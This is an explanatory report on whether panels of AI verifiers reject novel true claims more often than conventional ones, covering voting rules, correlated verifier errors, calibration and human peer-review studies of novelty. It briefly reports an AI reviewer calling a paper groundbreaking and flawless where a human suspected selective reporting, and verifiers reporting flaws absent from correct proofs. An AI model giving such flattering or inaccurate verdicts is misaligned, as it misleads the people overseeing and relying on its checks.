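# Do panels of AI verifiers reject novel true claims more often than conventional ones?

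## What the question asks and how a panel of AI verifiers works

An AI verifier is a model that judges whether a claim, answer or proof is correct. A panel consists of several verifiers that check the same piece of work and a procedure for combining their verdicts into one decision. Developers and researchers build panels because AI systems now produce answers, proofs and whole papers faster than people can check them. Some studies of human peer review find that experts mark down highly novel work, which raises the question of whether AI panels wrongly reject true claims more often when those claims are new or unexpected.

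One example of a novel true claim is that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, refuted the conjecture on July 19, 2026, using the company's model Claude Fable 5. It had been open since 1939, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026). The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move each point of a space to another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches or squeezes space around a point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map can always undo the first (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, 2026). Alpöge posted a map of three-dimensional space whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but which moves three different points, including (0,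 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that the news pleasantly surprised him.

Suppose that three language models receive the map before the news has spread. The first works out the partial derivatives, finds that the determinant is −2, and accepts the claim. The second makes an algebra mistake, finds a determinant that varies from point to point, and stops there because the wrong result agrees with the literature. The third does no algebra and replies that the conjecture is still open. Two of the three verdicts are "reject", so under a majority vote the panel rejects a true claim. The first model is called a correct minority because it has the right answer while most of the panel has a wrong one.

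The panel is invented, but Claude has given a reply like the last one in a real exchange. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that, a couple of days after the announcement, Claude was asked what mathematicians had believed and denied that any counterexample existed. Nobody had shown it the map in that exchange, so we can learn from its reply what it expected beforehand, but not how well it would have checked the map.

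### From prompt to decision

Each verifier in a panel receives a prompt containing the claim, usually the argument for it, and instructions on how to judge. The wording of the instructions can bias the verdict. *Hyperagents* (2026) reproduces two versions of a prompt for an AI paper reviewer, one telling the model to reject when unsure and the other to accept. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compared three prompts for judging proofs and found that results varied strongly between them.

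Some prompts also supply a reference answer. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave each judge a known correct proof and a grading rubric along with the proof to be graded. A claim that nobody has established before has no such reference, so a panel that performs well with one may do worse on new results. The loss may be small, since adding a correct proof or a rubric to the prompt improved performance by only 2 to 3% in the training runs of *Scaling Generative Verifiers*.

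Next, each verifier returns its own verdict, either a plain accept or reject or a score. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a typical design, in which nine models from seven families answer the same prompt without seeing each other's replies. A cheaper design runs one model several times and treats the runs as separate votes.

A voting rule then combines the verdicts. Under majority rule, the panel accepts a claim when more than half of the verifiers accept it. Unanimity requires all of them to accept, and under an any-one rule a single acceptance is enough. Panels that score claims often average the scores and set a pass mark.

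A panel can discuss an answer instead of voting on it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends an answer. Another may accept it, reject it, or challenge the single step that looks most suspicious, which the first model must then justify. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) writes five reviews of a paper, and a model acting as a conference area chair merges them into one.

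People expect panels to beat single judges because, as Kohli explains, models from different companies, trained on different data, should make different mistakes, and a vote should cancel them out. How well this works depends on error correlation, the degree to which verifiers are wrong on the same items. A related measure, the effective number of votes, is the number of fully independent verifiers that would provide as much information as the panel. For Kohli's nine judges, it was about two.

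### Where panels are in use

The simplest use of a panel is grading. Grayzel's three inexpensive models graded solutions to olympiad problems. On a sample of 200, they agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as two far more expensive models did. Their majority vote was no better than the strongest of the three alone.

Panels are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and training pushes the model toward the answers that scored above the group's average. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used two judges at once for medical and scientific questions. When the judges' ratings of an answer were too far apart, the method replaced its reward with the average of the remaining answers in its group, so the answer had no effect on the training. With one pair of judges,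 this discarded about 5% of answers, and the trained model scored higher on a medical benchmark (0.347) than with plain averaging of the same two judges (0.307) or with the best single judge (0.339). However, the model learns nothing from a correct answer that is discarded because only one judge rated it highly, and Liu and colleagues did not report how many of the discarded answers were correct.

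Other training pipelines rely even less on people. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system in which AI verifiers label difficult proofs without human annotation, and those labels are then used to improve the verifier. The system has a second layer of checking because verifiers sometimes reported flaws that the proofs did not contain, which can cause a correct proof to be rejected. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. This offers some reassurance about scattered mistakes, but not about mistakes that repeatedly affect the same kind of answer, since further training examples would repeat them rather than average them out.

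The use closest to the question is the review of AI-written research. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that publishes a submission if at least three of five AI reviewers vote to accept it. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, used three models from different companies as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that each model rated all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, and that papers averaging 4.0 or more went on to a human expert. GPT-5 was much harsher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average rating of 2.30 compared with 4.23, so whether a paper advanced depended heavily on which models were on the panel.

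### Two kinds of error and the novelty penalty

A verifier or a panel can reject a true claim (a false rejection) or accept a false one (a false acceptance). To count these errors, someone has to establish the truth through an external check, a test that does not rely on a model's opinion, such as an experiment, a run of the code or a machine-checked proof. The Jacobian counterexample has passed such a check. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules, to confirm both the determinant and the three points that map to the same point.

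The novelty penalty is a panel's false-rejection rate on novel true claims minus its false-rejection rate on conventional true claims. Conventional claims fit the existing literature or what it would lead a reader to expect, and novel claims depart from the literature or from those expectations. For example, a panel might judge 300 claims whose truth is known, of which 100 are false, 100 are true and conventional, and 100 are true and novel. The two sets of true claims are equally hard to check. If the panel accepts 15 of the false claims, its false-acceptance rate is 15%. If it rejects 10 of the conventional truths and 30 of the novel ones, its false-rejection rates are 10% and 30%, and the novelty penalty is 20 percentage points.

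The same panel's false-rejection rate across all 200 true claims is 20%, which doesn't reveal the gap. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues more generally that developers judge AI checkers by average performance, which can hide systematic failures.

The definition requires equal difficulty because new results are often harder to check than familiar ones, and a verifier that fails on hard claims is not necessarily biased against novelty. Some new results are easy to check, such as the Jacobian map, which takes some differentiation and arithmetic, while the proof of an entirely expected theorem can be hundreds of pages long.

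The panel effect is the panel's novelty penalty minus the average penalty of its members judging alone, so it measures what combining their verdicts adds. If the members in the example had an average penalty of 14 points, the panel effect would be +6 points, meaning the panel increased the penalty. If their average were 25 points, the effect would be −5 points, meaning the panel reduced it.

A verifier with good judgment can still have a novelty penalty. If most of the surprising claims it receives are false, and it cannot complete the check, rejecting them will usually be right. The penalty measures the true claims lost by doing so. Whether that loss is justified depends on how many false acceptances are prevented, which a false-rejection rate alone doesn't show.

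### New, unexpected and original

In this literature, "novelty" has at least three meanings. A claim can be new, meaning nobody has established it before; unexpected, meaning existing knowledge suggests it is false; or original enough to publish, meaning a reviewer finds its ideas worth reading. The first two bear on how likely a claim is to be true, because a new claim has no earlier confirmation and an unexpected one has some evidence against it. Originality is a judgment of worth, and a reviewer can find a claim original or dull whether or not it is true.

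In recent mathematics, the three do not always occur together. Scientific American describes an AI-generated proof of a conjecture about covering a graph with loops. The proof was new, but its result was the one conjectured, and it needed few new ideas because it combined methods that people had already tried. Epoch AI notes that even famously difficult problems may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed, and that experts can need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

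In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints and had OpenAI's GPT models try to settle them. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, so they disputed the conjectures more often than they supported them. These systems therefore routinely produce unexpected claims. Few of the counterexamples were original. Among those that came from the first two rounds of attempts and passed an AI review, about 60% used an object that a specialist would normally try.

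Some of the counterexamples relied on a gap in the wording, such as a graph with a single vertex that the authors had probably meant to exclude. A verifier that rejects such a counterexample may be answering the question the authors meant to ask, so any test of false rejection has to specify the exact statement beforehand. Jenne and colleagues also did not have experts confirm the results, so their numbers describe what AI systems propose and can't be used to calculate a false-rejection rate.

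Review panels tend to judge correctness and novelty together. The reviewers at Agents4Science assessed soundness, significance, clarity and originality, and then gave one overall rating. The reviewers on aiXiv weigh novelty alongside technical soundness. A low rating from such a panel may mean that it judged the claim wrong or that it judged the claim not new, and only the first judgment can count as a false rejection.

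### Three questions, and why both errors matter

The title question has three parts: whether a single verifier rejects novel truths more often than equally difficult conventional ones, whether combining verdicts widens or narrows that gap, and whether the result matters for people who use panels to oversee AI systems. Each part needs its own answer. Single verifiers could have a large gap that voting mostly cancels because each rejects different novel claims, or a modest gap that voting widens because most of them reject the same claims. No study appears to have measured the whole effect directly, on claims of known truth sorted by novelty, so the evidence has to come from studies of the separate parts.

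*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models when an overseer who cannot check a claim should rely on it. Using a correct result yields a value V, using an incorrect one does damage D, and ignoring a result yields zero. The overseer should then rely on a claim only if its probability of being correct is at least D/(V + D). When a false result does twice as much harm as a true one does good, that threshold is two thirds. A false acceptance does damage D and a false rejection forgoes V, so the right balance between them depends on how the result will be used. Where a mistake could be dangerous, it is reasonable to reject some true claims.

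Kuhle also models an AI referee with a pure novelty penalty. It accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and accepts a dissenting paper with probability r, whether or not the paper is right. True papers that agree always pass, while true papers that dissent fail with probability 1 − r, so the penalty is 1 − r. Suppose human researchers, working independently, answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the AI's answer is wrong. Of every 100 papers, the 20 wrong ones agree with the AI and all pass, while the 80 right ones pass at rate r. If r is below one quarter, fewer than 20 correct papers pass, and most published papers repeat the AI's mistake even though humans wrote all of them. Real referees presumably respond to evidence to some degree, but how much is an empirical question.

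False acceptances are also a problem. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), which lists conjectures that AI systems helped to refute that year, also mentions an alleged failure in which a claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture used an object outside the conjecture's terms without saying so. To limit false acceptances, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* admits an AI checker into its protocol only if the chance of its passing a false claim stays below a known bound, whatever strategy the system under examination uses. A checker that rejected every claim would meet this condition but be useless. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe the goal of human oversight as accepting correct output and overriding incorrect output case by case, which requires considering both kinds of error.

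Wrongly accepted claims also tend to be easier to find than wrongly rejected ones. People use accepted claims, and may discover that one is false when something built on it fails. They usually don't pursue rejected claims. At Agents4Science, 79 papers went on to human experts, who read them without seeing the AI reviews and could therefore expose excessive praise. In one case, Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and flawless, but the human reviewer suspected selective reporting. The experts did not read the 174 papers below the pass mark, so the conference could not learn whether the panel had rejected a correct and unexpected result.

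## What voting rules do to true claims that verifiers tend to doubt

Anyone who knows how often AI verifiers doubt a new true claim can calculate how likely a panel is to reject it, though probability theory does not supply that first figure. The basic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose that each member of a group chooses between two answers with the same probability of being right, and that their mistakes are independent, so knowing that one member is wrong tells us nothing about the others. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group (with an odd number of members) has a more reliable majority, and the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

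The theorem also works in reverse. When each verifier is more likely to reject a true claim than accept it, a larger panel is more likely to reject it by majority. If each verifier independently accepts the claim with probability p, a panel of three accepts it when all three accept or exactly two do, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.4 this is 35.2%, compared with 40% for a single verifier. With nine verifiers it falls to 26.7%, and with 101 to about 2%.

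A verifier that is usually right can still be wrong more than half the time on some kinds of claim. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of jurors who usually judge well but are probably wrong more often than right in trials where lying witnesses seem honest. An AI verifier could have the same problem with novel true claims, since much of what it has learned about the subject may point to the wrong answer.

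*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) proves that a majority of AI judges becomes exponentially less likely to accept a wrong answer as the number of judges grows, if the judges are independent and each accepts a wrong answer less than half the time. The paper's experiments matched the formula, but the judges' errors were artificial, made by a program that randomly flipped verdicts 25% of the time. Developers can't offer any such guarantee for a true claim that each real verifier accepts 40% of the time, because each verifier is wrong about it more than half the time. Developers also can't identify such a claim from the votes alone, because a false claim that verifiers accept 40% of the time produces the same pattern.

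Real judges have such blind spots. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the work of research and coding agents met specific requirements, and compared the verdicts with human labels on 2,458 items. Majority voting improved accuracy overall, with diminishing returns. But on the 19.8% of items that a judge usually got wrong, the share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. Some fall was inevitable because these items were selected for the judge's frequent errors. The 19.8% is more informative, since it means that voting made a correct verdict less likely on about one item in five. Peng and colleagues did not sort the items by novelty, so we can't tell whether unexpected truths were over-represented among those the judge usually got wrong.

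### One panel under three voting rules

Verifiers may doubt novel truths without going as far as rejecting most of them. Suppose that each verifier accepts 90% of conventional truths, 60% of novel truths and 10% of false claims. Its novelty penalty is 30 percentage points. Three such verifiers, judging independently, give these results:

| | One verifier | Majority of three | Unanimity of three | Any one of three |
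|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional truths accepted | 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| Novel truths accepted | 60% | 64.8% | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| Novelty penalty (points) | 30 | 32.4 | 51.3 | 6.3 |
| Panel effect (points) | n/a | +2.4 | +21.3 | −23.7 |
| False claims accepted | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Under unanimity, the panel accepts a claim only if all three verifiers accept it. For a novel true claim, the probability of this is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, so a 40% chance of rejection by each verifier becomes a 78.4% chance of rejection by the panel. Under the any-one rule, the panel rejects a novel true claim only if all three verifiers reject it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. However, this rule also accepts more than a quarter of false claims.

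Majority voting raises the acceptance rate for both kinds of truth here, since individual verifiers accept both more than half the time. The gap grows because the rate rises more for conventional truths (by 7.2 points, against 4.8). If individual verifiers accepted 80% of novel truths and 90% of conventional ones, voting would shrink the gap from 10 points to 7.6. At that 90% rate, a three-member majority narrows the gap if individual verifiers accept more than about 66% of novel truths and widens it if they accept fewer.

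Under majority rule, the effect of adding verifiers depends largely on whether each one accepts more or less than half of novel truths. As the panel grows, the acceptance of conventional truths levels off near 100% while the acceptance of novel truths keeps rising, so the penalty falls to 30.9 points with five verifiers, 28.7 with seven and 26.6 with nine. With enough independent verifiers, it would approach zero. If each verifier accepted only 40% of novel truths, the penalty would instead grow from 50 points with one verifier to 62 with three and 73 with nine, and it would approach 100.

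Researchers already use the two extreme rules. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares "pessimistic voting", which rejects a solution if any of 16 sampled judgments rejects it, with "optimistic voting", which rejects only if all 16 do. If the 16 judgments were independent and had the acceptance rates above, pessimistic voting would accept 18.5% of conventional truths and 0.03% of novel ones. The novelty penalty would be only about 18 points, much lower than with three verifiers, because the panel would also reject most conventional truths, so a small penalty isn't enough to make a panel good.

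Strict rules are useful for checking proofs because a flaw in a long proof is easy to miss. Most verifiers may accept a bad proof when only one spots the problem, and a majority vote would then accept it too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that majority voting was basically ineffective at grading solutions to olympiad problems, whereas pessimistic verification kept improving with more checks. The paper argues that the pessimistic rule seldom rejects correct proofs, because models usually give sound reasoning before they point to an error. That may hold for competition problems, where the result to be proved is not in doubt. It is less reassuring for a result that contradicts the literature, because a verifier has a reason to expect a flaw before it starts reading and, like DeepSeekMath-V2's verifiers, may report one that isn't there.

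### The trade between the two errors

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models the same trade-off in a firm whose managers decide which projects to fund. In a "hierarchy", two managers must approve a project in turn. In a "polyarchy", either manager can approve it alone. If each manager approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). Hierarchies therefore reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

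The two organizations differ only when the managers disagree, so the choice between them comes down to whether a project with a split vote is worth funding. Let p₁ be the probability that a manager approves a good project and p₂ the probability that a manager approves a bad one. Let G be the share of good projects multiplied by the gain from one, and B the share of bad projects multiplied by the loss from one. Sah and Stiglitz show that the polyarchy does better when

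G × p₁(1 − p₁) > B × p₂(1 − p₂).

With the acceptance rates used above, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for a conventional truth, 0.24 for a novel truth and 0.09 for a false claim. For conventional claims, then, a one-to-one split is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and it tells an overseer nothing. For novel claims a split is 2.7 times as likely if the claim is true. If half of the novel claims are true, one that splits a two-member panel has a 73% chance of being right, and a unanimity rule would throw it away. (This assumes that verifiers accept false novel claims at the same 10% rate as other false claims, which someone would have to measure.)

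Verifiers would also disagree often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how often a panel splits with at least two votes on each side. By that formula, nine independent verifiers would split this way on 93% of novel truths and 23% of conventional ones. An overseer who sees only the final decision would not know that the panel had split.

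Sah and Stiglitz concluded that enough managers, arranged in the right way, can make decisions as accurate as one likes if their individual judgments are better than random. Only the cost of reviewing limits this accuracy. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), works out how much agreement a committee should require. Intermediate thresholds can do much better than requiring either a single acceptance or unanimity. For example, a panel of nine independent verifiers that requires at least three acceptances accepts 97.5% of novel truths and 5.3% of false claims. But these results, like Condorcet's, depend on reviewers making their mistakes independently.

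### When verifiers share their doubts

Verifiers can fail to be independent even if they can't see each other's answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, votes that don't influence each other can still have common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts or methods. AI verifiers read the same claim and often the same prompt, and they have learned from much of the same literature. If they learned from that literature that a conjecture is probably true, several of them may doubt a correct counterexample for the same reason.

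In the extreme case where all three verifiers always agree, every voting rule returns the verdict of a single verifier. The panel accepts 90% of conventional truths, 60% of novel truths and 10% of false claims, so the novelty penalty stays at 30 points and the panel effect is zero. The panel can still mislead, because its agreement looks like confirmation but adds no evidence. As Sasahara and colleagues point out, a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether all its members are right or all are wrong. If each verifier is right 80% of the time, a unanimous verdict from three is right 98.5% of the time when they are independent, but only 80% of the time when they are copies of one another.

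Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how strongly the votes correlate. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studies three language models that give stock-trading signals. It assumes that each question has a hidden probability of a correct vote, and that the models vote independently given that probability. The probability varies between questions around an average p, which is the accuracy of one voter, and the more it varies, the more the votes correlate. The accuracy of a three-member majority goes from 3p² − 2p³ at a correlation of zero to p at a correlation of one. In the trading data the correlation was 0.96, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the votes had been independent.

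The table below shows the same model's results for the three verifiers above. Each cell gives the novelty penalty in points, followed by the share of false claims the panel accepts.

| Correlation between votes | Majority | Unanimity | Any-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32; 3% | 51; 0.1% | 6; 27% |
| 0.5 | 30; 9% | 41; 4% | 19; 17% |
| 1 | 30; 10% | 30; 10% | 30; 10% |

When verifiers' votes are correlated, every voting rule behaves more like a single verifier. Unanimity rejects fewer novel truths than it would with independent votes, but it also admits more false claims. The any-one rule admits fewer false claims, but also fewer novel truths. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that both patterns hold in general. It applies the analysis of Sah and Stiglitz to AI panels whose members make related mistakes.

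Li and Hai also show that when verifiers' errors are correlated, a majority vote still makes some errors however large the panel is. In their model, each verifier's judgment combines a component that all of them share with one of its own. A bigger panel averages out the individual components but not the shared one. The error rate of an infinitely large majority is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is the accuracy of one verifier, ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgments, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. Among open-weight models from different families, the average ρ on true items was about 0.58. With that value, an unlimited panel would still reject 37% of the novel truths in the example, compared with 40% for a single verifier. It would reject only 4.6% of the conventional ones, compared with 10%. Because adding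 verifiers would help conventional claims more, the novelty penalty would settle at about 32 percentage points, slightly above the 30 points for a single verifier.

So far the calculations have treated all novel truths alike. In practice, verifiers might find some easy and be misled by others. Suppose they accept half of the novel truths with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so a single verifier's novelty penalty is still 30 points. With three verifiers, the majority accepts 59.4% of novel truths and 97.2% of conventional ones, a penalty of 37.8 points. With nine, it accepts 54.9% of novel truths and 99.9% of conventional ones, a penalty of 45 points.

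Liu (2026) explains in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that repeated votes favor whichever answer is already more likely on a given item. Going from one vote to three changes the chance of a correct verdict by q(1 − q)(2q − 1), where q is the chance that a single vote is correct. This raises acceptance by 7.2 points for the claims at 0.9 and lowers it by 8.4 points for those at 0.3, an average loss of 0.6 points. As the panel grows, it accepts nearly all of the claims at 0.9 and nearly none of those at 0.3. Its acceptance of novel truths therefore falls toward 50%, even though each verifier accepts most of them on average, and the penalty approaches 50 points.

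This also makes the verdicts dependent, even if the verifiers judge each claim independently, because one rejection suggests that the claim belongs to the misleading half and that the others will reject it too. The table above assumed the same correlation for both kinds of truth, which kept the panel effect small under majority rule. Here the shared errors fall only on novel truths, and the panel effect is +15 points with nine verifiers. So we can't predict what a panel will do to novel claims just from how often verifiers disagree on average.

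A few votes per claim are enough to tell these situations apart. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two responses per item, on a test set with known answers, narrow down how accuracy will change with more votes. If verifiers accept every novel truth with probability 0.6, two independent verdicts will both be "accept" on 36% of them. If they accept half the truths with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but both verdicts will be "accept" on 45%.

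### When doubt is justified

The calculations so far count every true claim the panel rejects as a loss. The strongest objection is that they leave out how many novel claims are false. If most of them are, a panel that accepts novel claims despite its verifiers' doubts will accept many errors.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted claim is true depends on the share of submitted claims that are true. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, whether or not they are novel, and judges two groups of claims. In the first group, half of the claims are true. Out of every 1,000 claims it receives from this group, it accepts 400 true ones and 50 false ones, so an accepted claim is 89% likely to be true. In the second group, only 5% of the claims are true. Out of every 1,000, it accepts 40 true ones and 95 false ones, so an accepted claim is 30% likely to be true.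 Under Kuhle's rule with a threshold of two thirds, an overseer would rely on the claims accepted from the first group and ignore those accepted from the second, even though the verifier has no novelty penalty.

The prior probability affects the choice of voting rule in the same way. Li and Hai combine the prior and the relative harm of the two errors into one number, κ, which is the odds that a claim is false multiplied by how many times worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection. If the verifiers are independent, the panel should accept a claim when its number of acceptances is at least κ times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. For the novel claims in the three-verifier example, three acceptances are 216 times as likely if the claim is true, two are 16 times as likely, and one is 1.2 times as likely. If half of the novel claims are true and both errors are equally bad,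 κ is 1 and a single acceptance should be enough. If 5% are true, κ is 19 and the panel should require unanimity. It would then reject 78% of the novel truths, but no other way of counting the same votes would do better on average.

Setting the threshold according to the harm from each kind of error also worked on real votes. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking facts against evidence, grading school mathematics, reviewing code, and separating true answers from common misconceptions. They fitted their model to half of the items and tested it on the rest, with κ between 0.25 and 4. Setting the threshold this way reduced the loss by about 13% compared with majority voting, and allowing for correlation brought the total reduction to about 16%. They did not set a separate threshold for novel claims.

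A verifier can even have a large novelty penalty while the probabilities it reports are accurate. A verifier is calibrated if, among the claims to which it assigns a probability of 90%, 90% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose that it gives every claim either 90% or 10%, that it accepts the former and rejects the latter, and that it is perfectly calibrated for both conventional and novel claims:

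| | 1,000 conventional claims | 1,000 novel claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims given 90% (accepted) | 500, of which 450 true | 100, of which 90 true |
| Claims given 10% (rejected) | 500, of which 50 true | 900, of which 90 true |
| False-rejection rate | 50 of 500, or 10% | 90 of 180, or 50% |
| False-acceptance rate | 50 of 500, or 10% | 10 of 820, or 1.2% |

The novelty penalty is 40 points, even though a score of 90% or 10% means the same for both kinds of claim. The penalty arises because 50% of the conventional claims are true, compared with 18% of the novel ones. Because most novel claims in this example are false, more of them get a low score, and true novel claims are more likely to get one than true conventional claims.

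This is an instance of a theorem about algorithmic fairness. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a scoring system can meet three fairness conditions for two groups only if it predicts perfectly or both groups contain the same share of true cases. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and that false cases do too. In the table, true conventional claims average 82% and true novel claims 50%, so the second condition fails.

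Chouldechova (2017) reached a similar result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, while studying a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In the terms used here, her equation is

false-acceptance rate = s/(1 − s) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false-rejection rate),

where s is the share of claims that are true and v is the share of accepted claims that are true. In the table, v is 90% for both groups but s differs, so at least one of the error rates has to differ as well.

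However, neither result makes a novelty penalty unavoidable. Under Chouldechova's equation, the false-rejection rates can be equal if the false-acceptance rates differ. To accept 90% of the true novel claims in the table while keeping v at 90%, the verifier would have to accept only 2.2% of the false novel claims, versus 10% of the false conventional ones. It would therefore need to tell true from false better on novel claims than on conventional ones. That could be realistic for surprising claims that are easy to check, such as the Jacobian counterexample, where the low prior hardly matters once a verifier has done the algebra.

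The objection also depends on having the right prior. The 5% and 18% above are invented, and the real share would vary with the source of the claims. A system that tests each counterexample by computer before reporting it should produce a much higher share of true claims than one that reports its first guess, even if both contradict the literature equally often. A verifier that has learned to distrust all surprising claims equally would reject too many of the first system's claims.

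A panel can also count the same prior several times. Suppose a novel claim has a prior probability of 5%, and each of three verifiers finds separate evidence that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each verifier then gives the claim a 21% probability and rejects it. But the three pieces of evidence together are 125 times as likely if the claim is true, which raises its probability to 87%. All three verifiers have reasoned correctly, yet the panel rejects a claim it has good grounds to accept, even under the any-one rule. This happens because each verdict includes the same initial doubt and leaves out how strong the evidence was. If the verifiers had all found the same piece of evidence, though, 21% would be the right probability for the panel too.

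## Evidence from human peer review

Most of the evidence so far on whether reviewers doubt novel work more than other work comes from studies of people. In several grant competitions, reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, or to applicants with unusual records. But editors at 49 scientific journals accepted novel papers somewhat more often than others.

### Grant reviewers and novel proposals

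The most careful experiment took place in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, collected 150 short proposals for research on an endocrine disease and recruited 142 faculty members as evaluators. Each evaluator received a random block of 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 proposal-evaluator pairs. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reading it.

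To measure novelty, the researchers had a professional librarian label each proposal with about 12 of the standard keywords used to index papers in PubMed, a database of life-science research. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared in any paper in the database. A pair would be new, for instance, if it linked a disease to a laboratory method that no earlier paper on the disease had listed.

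Scores first rose with novelty and then fell, with the most novel fifth of proposals accounting for most of the drop. A straight line through the data puts the difference between the least and the most novel proposal at 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores. That figure needs some care because a straight line is a poor fit for a rise and fall. It also rests on only 689 of the 2,130 pairs, because the researchers had the authors' publication records only for proposals from inside the university.

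*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the work, reported that proposals lost 4.5 percentile ranks for each standard deviation of novelty, or about seven places among the 150 proposals. The working paper described a penalty that grew steadily with novelty, whereas the published article confines it to the high end. If the published description is right, moderately new work may face no penalty. Evaluators marked novelty down even though the organizers had asked for "out of the box" proposals, a request that evaluators who saw the call would have known about.

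The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which gives strong evidence about how the match between them affected scores. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was farthest away. The researchers could not randomize novelty, because changing how novel a proposal is means changing what it proposes. They instead adjusted for the author's publications and citations, the topic, the length, and the number of figures and references. With these adjustments, their model explained 43% of the variation in scores, close to the 48% explained when they gave every proposal its own baseline. They argue that hidden differences in quality can therefore explain little of the variation.

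Even after the adjustments, it remains possible that highly novel proposals really have worse prospects on average, in which case the evaluators were right to score them lower. Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they point out that if novel ideas were long shots with a small chance of a large success, their scores should have been more spread out, and they were not. This is weak evidence, since evaluators who all recognize a long shot may give it similar low scores. According to the 2012 working paper, doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty. The researchers prefer the explanation that experts judge new ideas by extending what they already know, and misread ideas too far beyond it.

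Other funders show a similar pattern, although these studies often measure the applicant's record rather than the proposal. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reports that Veugelers and colleagues studied the European Research Council and found that applicants who had published risky research won grants less often than those who had not. This was true of both early-career applicants and those with highly cited papers, so a weak record doesn't seem to be the reason. The paper also describes a Swiss program in which scientists who did novel research received lower ratings and fewer awards. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) cites a study by Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) of grant renewals at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where reviewers appear to penalize investigators who change direction.

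Japan is a partial exception. Competitively funded projects there produced more novel work on average than internally funded ones. This advantage held only for high-status researchers, and among low-status researchers competitively funded projects produced less novel work.

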